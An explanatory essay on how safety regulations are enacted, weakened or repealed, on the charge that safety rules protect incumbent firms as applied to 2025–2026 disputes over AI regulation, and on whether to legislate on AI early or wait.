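# Political backlash against safety rules, and what makes AI risk policy last

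## How safety rules are made and undone

A safety rule is a binding or official requirement meant to reduce the risk of harm from a technology or product. Governments have written such rules for nuclear reactors, crops, workplaces and, in the last few years, artificial intelligence. Complying costs money, and the firms that have to pay often resist. Backlash is that resistance organized into a campaign to block, weaken or undo a rule.

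The incumbent-protection charge turns up in these campaigns across very different industries. The charge is that a rule, whatever its stated purpose, helps established firms (incumbents) by burdening their rivals. This can be true even if nobody intended it, since a firm with a large legal department can absorb a new reporting duty more easily than a start-up can. Regulatory capture is a stronger accusation, that the regulated firms steered the rule, or the regulator, toward their own interests.

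Whether the charge succeeds is a question of durability, meaning how long a rule keeps its main requirements in force, especially after a change of government. Durability depends partly on who has the power to undo a rule and what they must do to undo it. The forms below are ordered roughly from easiest to hardest to undo.

### Promises, orders and guidance

A voluntary commitment is a firm's public promise to do something the law does not require, such as testing a product before release. The firm can drop it at any time without anyone else's approval.

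An executive order is a written directive from the US president, usually to federal agencies. An order has legal force only if it rests on the president's constitutional powers or on power that Congress has delegated, according to *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a guide from the Congressional Research Service (the research staff of the US Congress). A later president can generally revoke it with a new order. President Biden reversed major Trump policies this way on the day he took office in 2021, as the Congressional Research Service notes in a paper on presidential transitions. Congress can nullify an order that depends on delegated power, or protect its content by writing it into a statute. Agency rules that grew out of an order remain after it is revoked, unless they are repealed separately.

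Agency guidance is about as easy to undo. An agency uses guidance to explain how it interprets a law or plans to use its powers, without creating new legal duties. The Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law on how federal agencies make decisions, exempts guidance from public consultation, so the agency can usually withdraw it as quickly as it issued it.

### Agency rules and the Congressional Review Act

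An agency rule, or regulation, has the force of law because Congress has given the agency power to make it. The agency publishes a proposal, takes written public comments, answers the significant ones and publishes a final text, which normally takes effect at least 30 days later. To repeal the rule, the agency generally has to repeat this process. *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules* (Bowers and Sheffner, 2021) describes a repeal as in effect a new rule that replaces the old one. Courts examine a repeal as closely as they would a new rule. The agency must give good reasons for the change, address factual findings that supported the old rule and consider the people and firms that relied on it. Courts have typically required the same proposal and comment process for postponing a rule's compliance dates. But an agency can withdraw a final rule without consulting anyone if the rule is still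 waiting for publication in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Recent presidents have typically ordered this soon after taking office.

Congress has a shortcut. The Congressional Review Act, passed in 1996, lets it cancel a recent agency rule by simple majority, with the president's signature. The Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act (CRA)* (2026) sets out the steps:

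1. The agency sends its new rule to both houses of Congress.
2. Members have 60 days, leaving out long recesses, to introduce a resolution of disapproval, whose wording the Act fixes.
3. In the Senate, 30 senators can force the resolution out of committee. Debate stops at ten hours, nobody may amend the text, and opponents cannot filibuster, that is, hold up the vote until 60 senators agree to end debate. The House has no special fast track.
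4. If both houses pass the resolution and the president signs it, the rule loses force immediately, and the law treats it as though it had never taken effect.

If Congress ends its annual session too soon after receiving a rule, the review period restarts in the next session. The next Congress and president can therefore review rules that an outgoing administration finishes in its last months. Presidents have little reason to approve the cancellation of rules that their own agencies have just made, so the Act is mostly useful to a new administration that wants to undo its predecessor's rules. Congress had canceled 43 rules by October 2026, 16 of them in 2017–2018 and 23 in 2025–2026.

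Cancellation also restricts later governments, because the agency may not reissue the rule in "substantially the same" form unless a new law authorizes it. The Act does not define that phrase, and no court had applied it until August 2025. *The Congressional Review Act in 2025* (Hart-Curran, 2026) describes the case, in which a federal appeals court compared a 2024 rule on reporting data breaches with a much broader privacy order that Congress had canceled in 2017. Breach reporting had been only a small part of the older order, and the court held that the two were not substantially the same. A dissenting judge objected that agencies could now evade Congress with minor edits. If the majority's reading stands, an agency can reissue a canceled rule in parts.

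The Act reaches guidance documents as well as formal rules. It does not reach executive orders.

### State laws and preemption

A state legislature can repeal its own safety law by passing another bill, normally with the governor's signature. This may take a few months if one party controls both the legislature and the governorship. Federal law can also undo a state safety law through preemption, the rule under the US Constitution that federal law overrides conflicting state law.

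Congress can expressly preempt state laws by stating in a statute which ones it displaces. Courts can also infer preemption from a federal law that contains no such statement. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019) divides inferred preemption into two kinds. Field preemption applies where federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that no room remains for state rules. Conflict preemption applies where nobody could obey both laws, or where the state law is an obstacle to what Congress set out to achieve. Congress can limit preemption with a savings clause, a provision that preserves certain categories of state law. The clause's effect depends greatly on its exact wording (Duke University, 2022).

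The effect of preemption on safety depends on what the federal law puts in place of the state rule. Preempting a strict state rule abolishes it if nothing replaces it, but preserves its protections if the federal law sets an equally strict national rule.

In 2025 Congress undid state rules without passing an ordinary statute. The Clean Air Act lets California set stricter vehicle emission standards than the national ones if the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) grants a waiver. Congress canceled three of these waivers under the Congressional Review Act, although its own audit office and the Senate's parliamentarian had both said that the waivers were not rules under that act. California and other states sued, arguing that Congress had actually struck down state rules. According to Hart-Curran, the court had not ruled by February 2026. If Congress prevails, it will need only a bare majority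 in the Senate to undo some state rules that depend on federal permission.

### Federal statutes and EU regulations

To repeal a federal statute, both houses of Congress must pass a new one, and either the president must sign it or Congress must override the veto. The bill usually needs 60 of 100 votes in the Senate, according to the federal regulation tracker run by the American Action Forum, a policy institute. Courts can strike a statute down, but only for violating the Constitution. Passing a safety statute in the first place usually takes 60 Senate votes too.

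An EU regulation is a law that binds people and firms in every member state without the need for national legislation. A directive sets goals that each state writes into its own law. Only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose to amend or repeal either one. The European Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, normally both have to agree.

Existing laws can be hard for opponents to remove, as Gravey and Jordan's *Policy dismantling at EU level* shows in its history of EU environmental law between 1992 and 2016. In 1992 the British government, which held the Council's rotating presidency, wanted to cut existing laws and asked the Commission for a list of candidates. The Commission offered 20 proposals that had not yet become law, and no existing laws. The British then drew up their own list, which included 37 directives and regulations already in force.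 France and Germany produced lists too. Gravey and Jordan find little dismantling, partly because some early attempts were symbolic and later ones never assembled a broad enough coalition. The study covers only one field and ends in 2016, so it is better evidence of how the obstacles work than of what will happen to newer laws.

### Emptying a rule without repealing it

Officials who oppose a law but cannot repeal it may still be able to stop it from working. *Administrative Sabotage*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, argues that presidents press agencies to nullify their own programs because repeal through Congress is so difficult.

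The simplest way to undo a safety rule is to delay it. In July 2025 the EPA extended the deadlines for oil and gas companies to meet standards on methane and other emissions. It skipped advance public comment by invoking "good cause", an exception that courts have treated as essentially an emergency procedure. *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026) describes the lawsuit that environmental groups then brought. In December the EPA issued a final version, having by then taken comments, and the court dismissed the challenge to the first version as moot. A court reached the same result in July 2026 in a case about steel plants, saying that even if the EPA had lacked good cause, "we could provide no meaningful relief". The companies got their extra time immediately, and no judge decided whether skipping advance comment was lawful.

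Legislators can narrow a safety rule's reach through the budget. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces workplace safety rules, and each year Congress attaches a condition to its funding that restricts inspections of small employers in industries considered low risk. The safety standards for those employers stay the same. Occupational Health & Safety's *Inspector General Flags OSHA Data Gaps and Mine Emergency Readiness* (2026) reports that OSHA may have carried out nearly 500 inspections barred by this condition in 14 months. Similarly, in Europe, *Many faces of dismantling* (Pollex and Lenschow, 2019) argues that non-legislative acts, the technical measures that fill in a law's details, can change the effect of an environmental law after it passes.

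In *Structural Deregulation*, Freeman and Jacobs (2021) contrast the open repeal of particular rules with cuts to staff and leadership, which are harder to see. Open repeal usually has to follow public procedures, courts can review it, and the next administration can reverse it fairly easily. When an agency has lost its experts and its budget, the law offers little basis for a lawsuit, and the next administration has to spend time rebuilding before it can govern. Freeman and Jacobs treat the first Trump administration as the most extreme recent case, but they trace the tactic back to Nixon and Reagan and expect that a president of any party could use it.

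Falling staff numbers do not prove that anyone meant to stop a rule from being enforced, though. OSHA had 846 inspectors in February 2024 and 736 in June 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Worker Safety Agency Lost Scores of Inspectors Under Trump 2.0* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Workplace Safety Chief Calls New Inspectors Top Priority* attributes the decline partly to ordinary departures and to a hiring freeze that dates from January 2023, under President Biden. The agency's new head said he wanted to hire inspectors.

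Courts can also undo a rule, either by striking it down or by reading the underlying statute so narrowly that little of the rule remains. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the US Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. The ruling left in place earlier decisions upholding particular agency actions, so it did not wipe out old rules. The risk is greater for a new rule that stretches an old statute to cover a technology its drafters had never heard of.

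### Policy feedback

Policy feedback is the way a rule, once in force, creates supporters or opponents who then affect its survival. The 1978 law that deregulated US airlines created supporters in the new carriers that owed their existence to it, while several of the old system's main beneficiaries went bankrupt. Kelman recounts this in *How to sustain reforms*, drawing on a book by the political scientist Eric Patashnik. The EU environmental laws on Britain's 1992 list had made the British government an opponent because it was having trouble carrying them out at home.

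The airline law removed controls rather than adding them, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show that safety rules gain supporters as easily. Most of the reforms Patashnik studied eroded, often without repeal, as later policies defeated their purpose but left the text in place.

### The outcome scale

A rule that has come under attack can end up in one of four states. A fifth label covers proposals that never became rules.

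| Outcome | What happened |
|---|---|
| Reversed | The government repealed or revoked the rule without an equivalent replacement |
| Weakened | Officials narrowed, delayed, defunded or stopped enforcing the rule, or replaced it with a milder one |
| Kept | The main requirements remain in force |
| Strengthened | The government added requirements or extended the rule to more firms or products |
| Blocked before enactment | The proposal never took effect as law |

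Blocked proposals need a separate count because they are evidence of opponents' strength but not of how durable rules are. Announcements do not count at all, since a minister who promises to repeal rules and then does not act has left them in place. The scale also misses rules that stay the same while the technology changes. Such a rule's text and enforcement may be intact even as it protects fewer people every year.

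The distinction between "kept" and "weakened" matters most, as a hypothetical rule shows. Suppose a country requires every warehouse that stores large batteries to pass a yearly fire inspection, and employs 50 inspectors. A new government leaves the text alone but dismisses 45 of them. The remaining five can reach each warehouse about once in ten years. Someone who looks only at the statute would record the rule as kept, though a warehouse manager might say it was gone. On the scale above, it is weakened. The duty still exists, and a later government could revive it by hiring inspectors, without passing a new law.

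Suppose ten safety rules come under attack. Governments repeal two, weaken three without repealing them, and leave five alone. The loss rate is 20 percent if only repeals count, but 50 percent if weakened rules count too. Errors in such a count are also likely to understate the losses, because a repeal is published in an official journal, while an unfilled inspector's post often isn't recorded anywhere.

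## The view that safety rules protect large firms and should be undone

Opponents of a safety rule usually complain that it costs too much or slows an industry down. The claim that it protects large firms from new competitors gives them another reason to want it repealed. In this view, the public loses the products and lower prices that new firms would have brought, and gets little safety in exchange.

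### Stigler's market for regulation

The classic source is the economist George Stigler's 1971 article *The Theory of Economic Regulation*. Stigler attacked the idea that governments regulate only to correct market failures. He argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He treated it as a product that politicians supply and firms obtain through lobbying, campaign money or jobs for officials who leave office. The regulation may then keep competitors out. Readers have identified the article with "regulatory capture" ever since, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase in it.

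Consumers could bid too, and they far outnumber the firms. Stigler's explanation for why they lose draws on Mancur Olson's work on how groups organize, according to ProMarket (2021), an online publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center. Suppose a rule costs each of 100 million customers one dollar a year and brings ten firms $10 million each. Most customers will never hear of the rule, and none will spend an afternoon fighting over a dollar, but each firm will hire a lobbyist.

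People who hold this view often cite airlines. The Civil Aeronautics Board controlled which US airlines could fly which routes, and in 40 years it never approved a new trunk carrier, or major long-distance airline. The columnist Erick Erickson uses the board as a warning about AI regulation in The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026). But when Congress deregulated routes and fares in 1978, it kept the rules on aircraft safety, so the airline case supports removing barriers to entry much more than it supports removing safety rules.

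Stigler's mechanism has held up better than his generalization. Another essay in ProMarket lists five core weaknesses in his article, the first being that he "overclaims". Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes the economist Sam Peltzman's defense of a less absolute version. Two of Peltzman's examples involve safety. Drug companies in the United States must prove that new medicines are safe and effective, and large firms handle the expense far better than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but its compliance costs led many smaller banks to leave the business. Peltzman argues that a rule can do good on balance and still damage competition.

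### Bootleggers and Baptists

Voters rarely demand a law to enrich an industry, so Stigler's theory needs an account of how such laws pass. The economist Bruce Yandle supplied one that people still quote in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Some American communities banned alcohol sales on Sundays. Bootleggers, who sold illegal liquor, favored the ban because it closed their legal competitors for a day, and Baptists favored it because they thought drinking on the Sabbath was wrong. Lee explains in *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* that the bootleggers' financial interest might not have been enough to win the ban. The Baptists gave legislators a reason they could state in public.

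Yandle concluded that industry and labor want regulators to give them "protection from competition", as well as from new technology and from losses that threaten profits and jobs (quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2025). A well-drafted rule could provide all of this while citizens believed it served only the public interest. When the theory is applied to AI, researchers who fear a catastrophe are the Baptists and the leading AI companies are the bootleggers.

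The theory can hold even if the Baptists are right, because a ban on Sunday alcohol sales could both reduce drinking and enrich bootleggers.

Yandle's theory also implies that captured rules are hard to repeal. In a 1999 follow-up, he wrote that lasting social regulation evolves when it is "demanded by both of two distinctly different groups", a line that Rick Reviews Books' *Author Interview* (2014) quotes. A rule that incumbents like has wealthy defenders as well as principled ones. If Yandle is right, governments should find it easiest to undo the safety rules that large firms dislike, and the rules that most protect those firms should last longest.

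### Raising rivals' costs

A firm can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its competitors' costs more. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. It does not require corrupt officials, and a firm may be open about its advantage. In 2018, when Congress was considering rules for social media, Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, said that complying with more rules is something "a larger company like ours inherently just has the resources to go do". He admitted that a smaller company just starting out might find it harder. The magazine Reason quotes both remarks.

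In a hypothetical example, a rule costs every firm $2 million a year, mostly for lawyers, auditors and reports whose price doesn't depend on the firm's sales. One firm has yearly revenue of $10 million and another has $10 billion. Before the rule, each kept 10 percent of its revenue as profit.

| | Small firm | Large firm |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $10 million | $10 billion |
| Profit before the rule | $1 million | $1 billion |
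| Cost of the rule as a share of revenue | 20% | 0.02% |
| Profit after the rule | $1 million loss | $998 million |
| Profit if the rule exempts the small firm | $1 million | $998 million |

Relative to revenue, the small firm's burden is a thousand times heavier. It has to raise its prices, find a patient investor or close.

It is less obvious that the large firm gains. If the small firm closes and the large one picks up all its customers at the same 10 percent margin, it earns an extra $1 million a year, half of what the rule costs it. Three such rivals would have to close before it came out ahead. The large firm has a much stronger motive to support the rule if it fears that a new competitor will grow. A start-up that eventually took 1 percent of its sales would cost it $10 million a year in profit, so $2 million would be a low price for preventing that.

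With a small-firm exemption, which spares firms below a stated size, the small firm pays nothing and keeps its $1 million. The large firm still pays $2 million but no longer gets anything in return, so a purely selfish incumbent should oppose the rule in this form or lobby to remove the exemption.

The effect of an exemption largely depends on where it ends. If it ends at $20 million of revenue, a firm that grows past that point takes on a $2 million cost, which is 10 percent of its revenue and its entire profit, so it may prefer to stay small. At a cutoff of $500 million, the same cost is 0.4 percent of revenue. An exemption also does not help a rival above the cutoff if the rule forbids its business model.

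### The charge against AI rules

Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Vance also suggested that AI companies asking for regulation might simply be trying to crush their future competitors, as Platformer reported in *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

That October, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". Sacks was replying to a post by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, according to *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025).

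Clark called the attack "perplexing". The dispute seems to have grown out of Anthropic's support for SB 53, a California transparency law for AI developers, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Clark argued that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit the whole industry, and compared them to labels on food and medicine. He also hoped to avoid the "reactive, restrictive regulatory approach" that he thought nuclear power had ended up with.

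No other major AI company publicly supported SB 53. OpenAI said it could "live with it", but only after the law passed. This weakens the charge that safety rules protect large firms, since rules that did so should appeal to more than one of them.

Another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, accused safety groups of trying to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country" by using their influence in California, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. Most people in this dispute had a stake in it. Hoffman, for example, who called Anthropic "one of the good guys", is a partner at a venture capital firm that had invested in it.

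#### Open models and a "DMV for AI"

In 2026 the argument turned to new entrants and to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. By then Sacks had moved from his post as czar to the president's science council. In July he and other critics argued that closer scrutiny of open-weight models could entrench the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release them. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) also reports the reply from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that developers can no longer revoke access or update the safeguards once they release the weights. Both sides can be right. A rule that required developers to be able to withdraw a dangerous model would address a real risk, but it would also stop any developer it covered from releasing weights, whatever its resources.

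Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) argues that start-ups and open-source developers would have a much harder time than OpenAI, Google and Anthropic under proposals to certify AI companies. Those three firms already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complex process.

In August the investor Gavin Baker criticized Anthropic on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Amodei responded on X that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies, which build the most capable models, while giving smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules Anthropic had favored exempted companies whose revenue or training costs fell below a threshold, or covered only the most advanced models. In the exchange that followed, Sacks wrote that a regulatory agency would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that license American drivers. He argued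 that it would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval" and handicap the United States against China.

Kahn (2026) takes up the comparison and defends the DMV in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, a column for Fortune. Restaurants in San Francisco must obey food safety and labor rules, and the city still has more than 3,000 of them. Kahn concedes that large chains probably comply more easily, but thinks the public is better off with the rules. He makes the same argument about cars. These examples show that safety rules and lively competition can coexist. They are weaker evidence about AI, because opening a sandwich shop takes far less money than training a frontier model, and losing a competitor matters more in a market that has only a few.

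#### The autumn of 2026

The accusations grew sharper in September, when an Anthropic researcher's resignation drew public attention to AI risk. Sacks suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). "I think this is becoming a panic," he said in an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. He also asked why companies that wanted to slow down needed the government's permission (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). The usual answer is that a company that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors, while a rule slows all of them.

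In *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* (2026), Washington Examiner columnist Timothy Carney argued that "capture" is the wrong word because it implies that the regulator was once independent. Companies don't need to capture anything, he wrote, because "Big Business has custody, as the father of the regulations". R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* explains how firms could gain this influence without a conspiracy. Lawmakers who feel public pressure but lack expertise turn for help to the firms they mean to regulate. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes fast, its developers know far more than officials do, and a few companies hold most of the resources.

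Others argued that Anthropic had a financial motive for supporting regulation. In *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, Doescher (2026) argues that the company cannot afford for AI to stop being an effective oligopoly unless its revenue keeps accelerating. A separate Washington Examiner op-ed accused Anthropic of trying to "pull the ladder up" by endorsing new liability, disclosure and chip-export rules.

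Some people who worry about regulatory capture do not want fewer rules. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) called President Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but also warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

At the end of November, Amodei published a plan with five kinds of regulation for frontier companies, and noted that Anthropic had already adopted some of them voluntarily. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the plan was received coolly outside Anthropic. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (Political Wire, 2026) also suggested that perhaps the companies "just want regulation to cement their market position".

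The plan offers mixed evidence that safety rules protect large firms. One proposal would make frontier companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This would slow the leaders most and give followers time to catch up. Mandatory outside testing could favor large firms, because a newcomer that reached the frontier would also have to pay for it, without the incumbents' experience or revenue.

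#### Large firms on the other side

AI companies have also fought rules they had seemed to want. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Congress that regulation was "essential" but was lobbying against a minor safety provision within fifteen months, according to AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator, but concedes that the technology industry has been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats" in recent decades. This concession is somewhat more credible because it goes against the paper's own argument.

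This reply was stronger in 2025 than it is now. By July 2026, Axios was reporting that the people with the most money and computing power were lobbying hardest for regulation. But their motive may not be to keep rivals out. The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026) reports that executives wanted a formal framework after the government imposed export controls on Anthropic and managed the launch of an OpenAI model case by case. A company that already faces improvised restrictions may prefer a rule it can plan around.

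### What researchers have found

Accusations in the press are a poor guide to how common regulatory capture is. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, draws on 17 anonymous interviews with AI policy experts, held in January and February 2024 and lasting 40 to 60 minutes each. The interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, five academics and researchers, and people from think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Most were in the United States and a few in Europe. The researchers contacted nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time.

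They defined capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence. This definition is broader than Sacks's accusation because it includes companies successfully lobbying for weak rules. Most interviewees worried that capture would produce weak regulation or none. Most did not think US AI policy had already been captured, though many were concerned about the industry's influence. Interviewees saw that influence mainly in agenda-setting (15 of 17 interviews) and direct advocacy (13).

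Only three interviewees discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and two were doubtful. One thought developers were not yet trying to create regulatory barriers to entry because they had yet to sell their products successfully. Another thought such barriers hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars. The third, a former congressional staffer, described something close to raising rivals' costs, in which large companies get their existing practices written into law so that competitors have to match them.

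These interviews are now mainly of historical interest. By August 2026 Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year, according to a Bloomberg report that Kahn cites, so developers have learned to sell their products. The other doubt, about the cost of training, is still reasonable. But interviews with 17 experts, chosen partly through referrals, cannot show how often companies seek rules to exclude rivals, and Wei and colleagues left out the companies whose staff were most likely to know.

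Later research hasn't settled the matter. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) coded 100 news articles for signs of capture. Researchers had collected 25 of them, and the other 75 were Reuters stories from around three AI summits between 2023 and 2025. The study found 249 instances of tactics such as lobbying, ignoring existing laws and hiring former officials. The most common justification, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 percent of the articles.

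Coding the articles by tactic took a lot of judgment. Two people read each article, and before discussing their differences they had chosen exactly the same tactics for 21 articles and no tactics in common for 35. Birhane and colleagues also say that they do not measure how much capture occurs. They and the 2024 interviewees mostly describe an industry resisting rules. If that is the more common form of capture, repealing a safety rule may be what the industry was lobbying for.

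### Three claims that need different evidence

People arguing about regulatory capture often conflate three claims, each of which can be true without the others: that a firm supports a rule, that the rule helps the firm, and that the rule fails to reduce risk.

It is easiest to check whether a firm supports a rule, though public statements aren't enough. Wei and colleagues note that many companies that back AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. Lobbying records and proposed amendments are better evidence. It would be telling, for example, if a company praised a bill in public but privately asked legislators to remove the bill's exemption for small firms.

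To show that a rule helps a firm, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without it. They need to know how many firms entered and left the market before and after the rule, how market shares changed, and how much firms of different sizes spent on compliance. A comparison with a similar market without the rule would also help. A simple count of closures can mislead, because small American banks, for example, had been disappearing for decades before Dodd-Frank passed in 2010. There is almost no such data for AI, because California's law took effect only in 2026.

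Determining whether a rule reduces risk requires data on harm, such as injuries, failures or contaminated products, from before and after the rule. Evidence about profits and lobbying is not enough, because a rule can benefit large firms and still reduce risk. A drug company may welcome safety trials that its rivals cannot afford, for example, and those trials may still keep dangerous drugs off the market. Where the feared event is rare or has never happened, researchers must rely on near misses and on tests of whether the required precautions work.

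Even if a safety rule benefits incumbents, supporters of repeal have to show either that the rule does little for safety or that the lost competition does more harm than it prevents. They also have to explain why an exemption or simpler paperwork wouldn't solve the problem.

Sacks has an argument that partly meets this demand. He wrote in August 2026 that Amodei thinks frontier AI is too powerful to distribute, whereas "we believe it is too powerful to centralize". If concentrated control of AI is dangerous, a rule that drives out small developers could make the public less safe even if it works as intended. But this argument works only if the rule is an important cause of the concentration. Amodei agrees that AI tends to concentrate economic power, but he attributes this to the computing power needed to train and run the models. If he is right, most of the concentration would remain if the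 safety rules were undone.

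## Whether to pass rules early, wait, or build support first

Many people who agree that a new technology needs some safety rules disagree about when to pass them. Some would legislate as soon as they have a majority. Others would wait until the dangers are clearer, because they expect hasty rules to be bad and to create lasting opposition. Political scientists who study how laws survive often focus less on timing than on who will defend a law after it passes.

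### Legislating while the votes exist

The case for passing rules early is that chances to pass a law are rare and short, and that laws tend to stay once they pass. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, applies the first point to AI in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* (2026). Writing early that year, he expected deadlock until the congressional elections in November, because Democrats could probably get better terms on any law by waiting, and could meanwhile campaign against the Republicans' record on technology. After the elections, that reason to stall would disappear, and growing public concern would leave few lawmakers content to have done nothing.

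Leicht expected this opening to close around late 2027, once the presidential primaries were under way. Candidates who want to campaign on an issue have a reason to leave it unresolved.

His forecast of deadlock held up. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that by September 2026, cyber incidents had raised fears that developers were losing control of frontier models. Even so, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the window for passing a law before the elections as "essentially shut". Senator John Kennedy, a Republican with his own AI bill, told Everett and Gold that passing a law would be impossible before the elections and probably for the rest of the year.

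Leicht's optimism about the period after the elections looks shakier. He thought President Trump would probably sign whatever Congress agreed on, since a veto could hurt Vice President Vance's chances of becoming president. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, warns that a bill will have to survive a veto from an administration that still wants light regulation. Londono writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that would welcome a light bill, but a veto is still a real obstacle.

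Advocates have misjudged a political opening before. Leicht concluded in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024) that people tried to pass more in the two years after ChatGPT's release than was politically possible. He also doubts that a law passed in a hurry would be good. Lawmakers who mainly need to have done something might trade broad preemption of state laws for a few narrow provisions on current harms, which could leave the public less protected than before.

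Some people who want rules passed early would therefore accept whatever law they can get, including state law. An essay in Lawfare (2025) responds to three scholars who wanted to ban state AI laws in favor of uniform federal rules, which they expected to follow. It grants that preferring national rules probably improves the law on average, but argues for dropping that preference when it stops doing so.

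Research on referendums that narrowly passed or failed suggests that many laws last once they pass, but some proposed AI rules never became law. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) describes a reporting rule that the US Commerce Department proposed under President Biden. It would have required developers of the most advanced models to tell the government about their safety tests and how they protected their model weights. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would have had to send one email every few months. OpenAI and Anthropic suggested changes, but no affected company objected to the basic idea. The proposal still went no further after President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI.

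The rule depended on an order that one person could cancel, so acting early, cheaply and without much industry resistance was not enough to make it last. Commenters under *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disagree about whether the order also did harm. One argues that acting without Congress made it harder to win the laws that needed to follow. Another replies that the order brought regulating AI training into mainstream debate. Both effects are plausible, but nobody has measured them.

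### Waiting for better knowledge

David Collingridge gave the classic statement of the timing problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). As Chesterman (2023) explains, Collingridge argued that society can still control a technology in its early stages, but doesn't yet know enough about the harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, in Collingridge's words, "change has become expensive, difficult and time consuming".

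Collingridge's dilemma gives a reason to wait, because a new technology's effects are hard to predict, and a reason not to, because the technology is hard to control once it is widely used. People often cite it as a reason to wait. Collingridge did not think the problem was hopeless, and according to *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), he favored governance that adapts as evidence comes in.

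Early regulators have worried about the wrong things. When steam trains were new, the authorities feared that passengers would run out of oxygen above 20 miles an hour and neglected the boilers, which exploded. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) tells this story but still rejects waiting, because doing nothing is also a decision. Early rules can also become outdated quickly. Winter and Bullock give the example of the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, a US law on home taping that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost at once. China's first rules on generative AI aged just as badly, and regulators had to respond again in less than a year, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Chicken or the Egg of AI Regulation*.

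Dean Ball, the main staff writer of the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan, argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast that year for waiting to pass rules. He takes the risks seriously, but his main worry is that "regulation invites path dependency", meaning that early choices are hard to reverse. His example is open-source AI, which might be the best protection against a few companies gaining too much power, or might turn out to be terrible. A law written now could end it before anyone finds out which.

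He also says it is uncertain how future systems will learn new skills. If they learn by holding more text in working memory, the rules need not change much. If they constantly rewrite their own weights, a safety test done before release may be of little use for judging the system a month later.

Ball makes an exception for dangers that experts can already define. Quantum computers should be able to break today's encryption, so governments were right to develop replacements in advance. He treats parts of biosecurity and cybersecurity the same way.

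Dean Ball's own record shows what waiting can mean in practice. In 2024 he opposed SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models, partly because he thought its liability provisions were premature. The governor vetoed it. About a month after the bill's final amendments, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length. Because of o1, Ball decided the risks were closer than he had thought, and in 2025 he supported SB 53, a milder successor. He has since joined OpenAI to build a policy team, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, so he now has a stake in the outcome that he lacked then.

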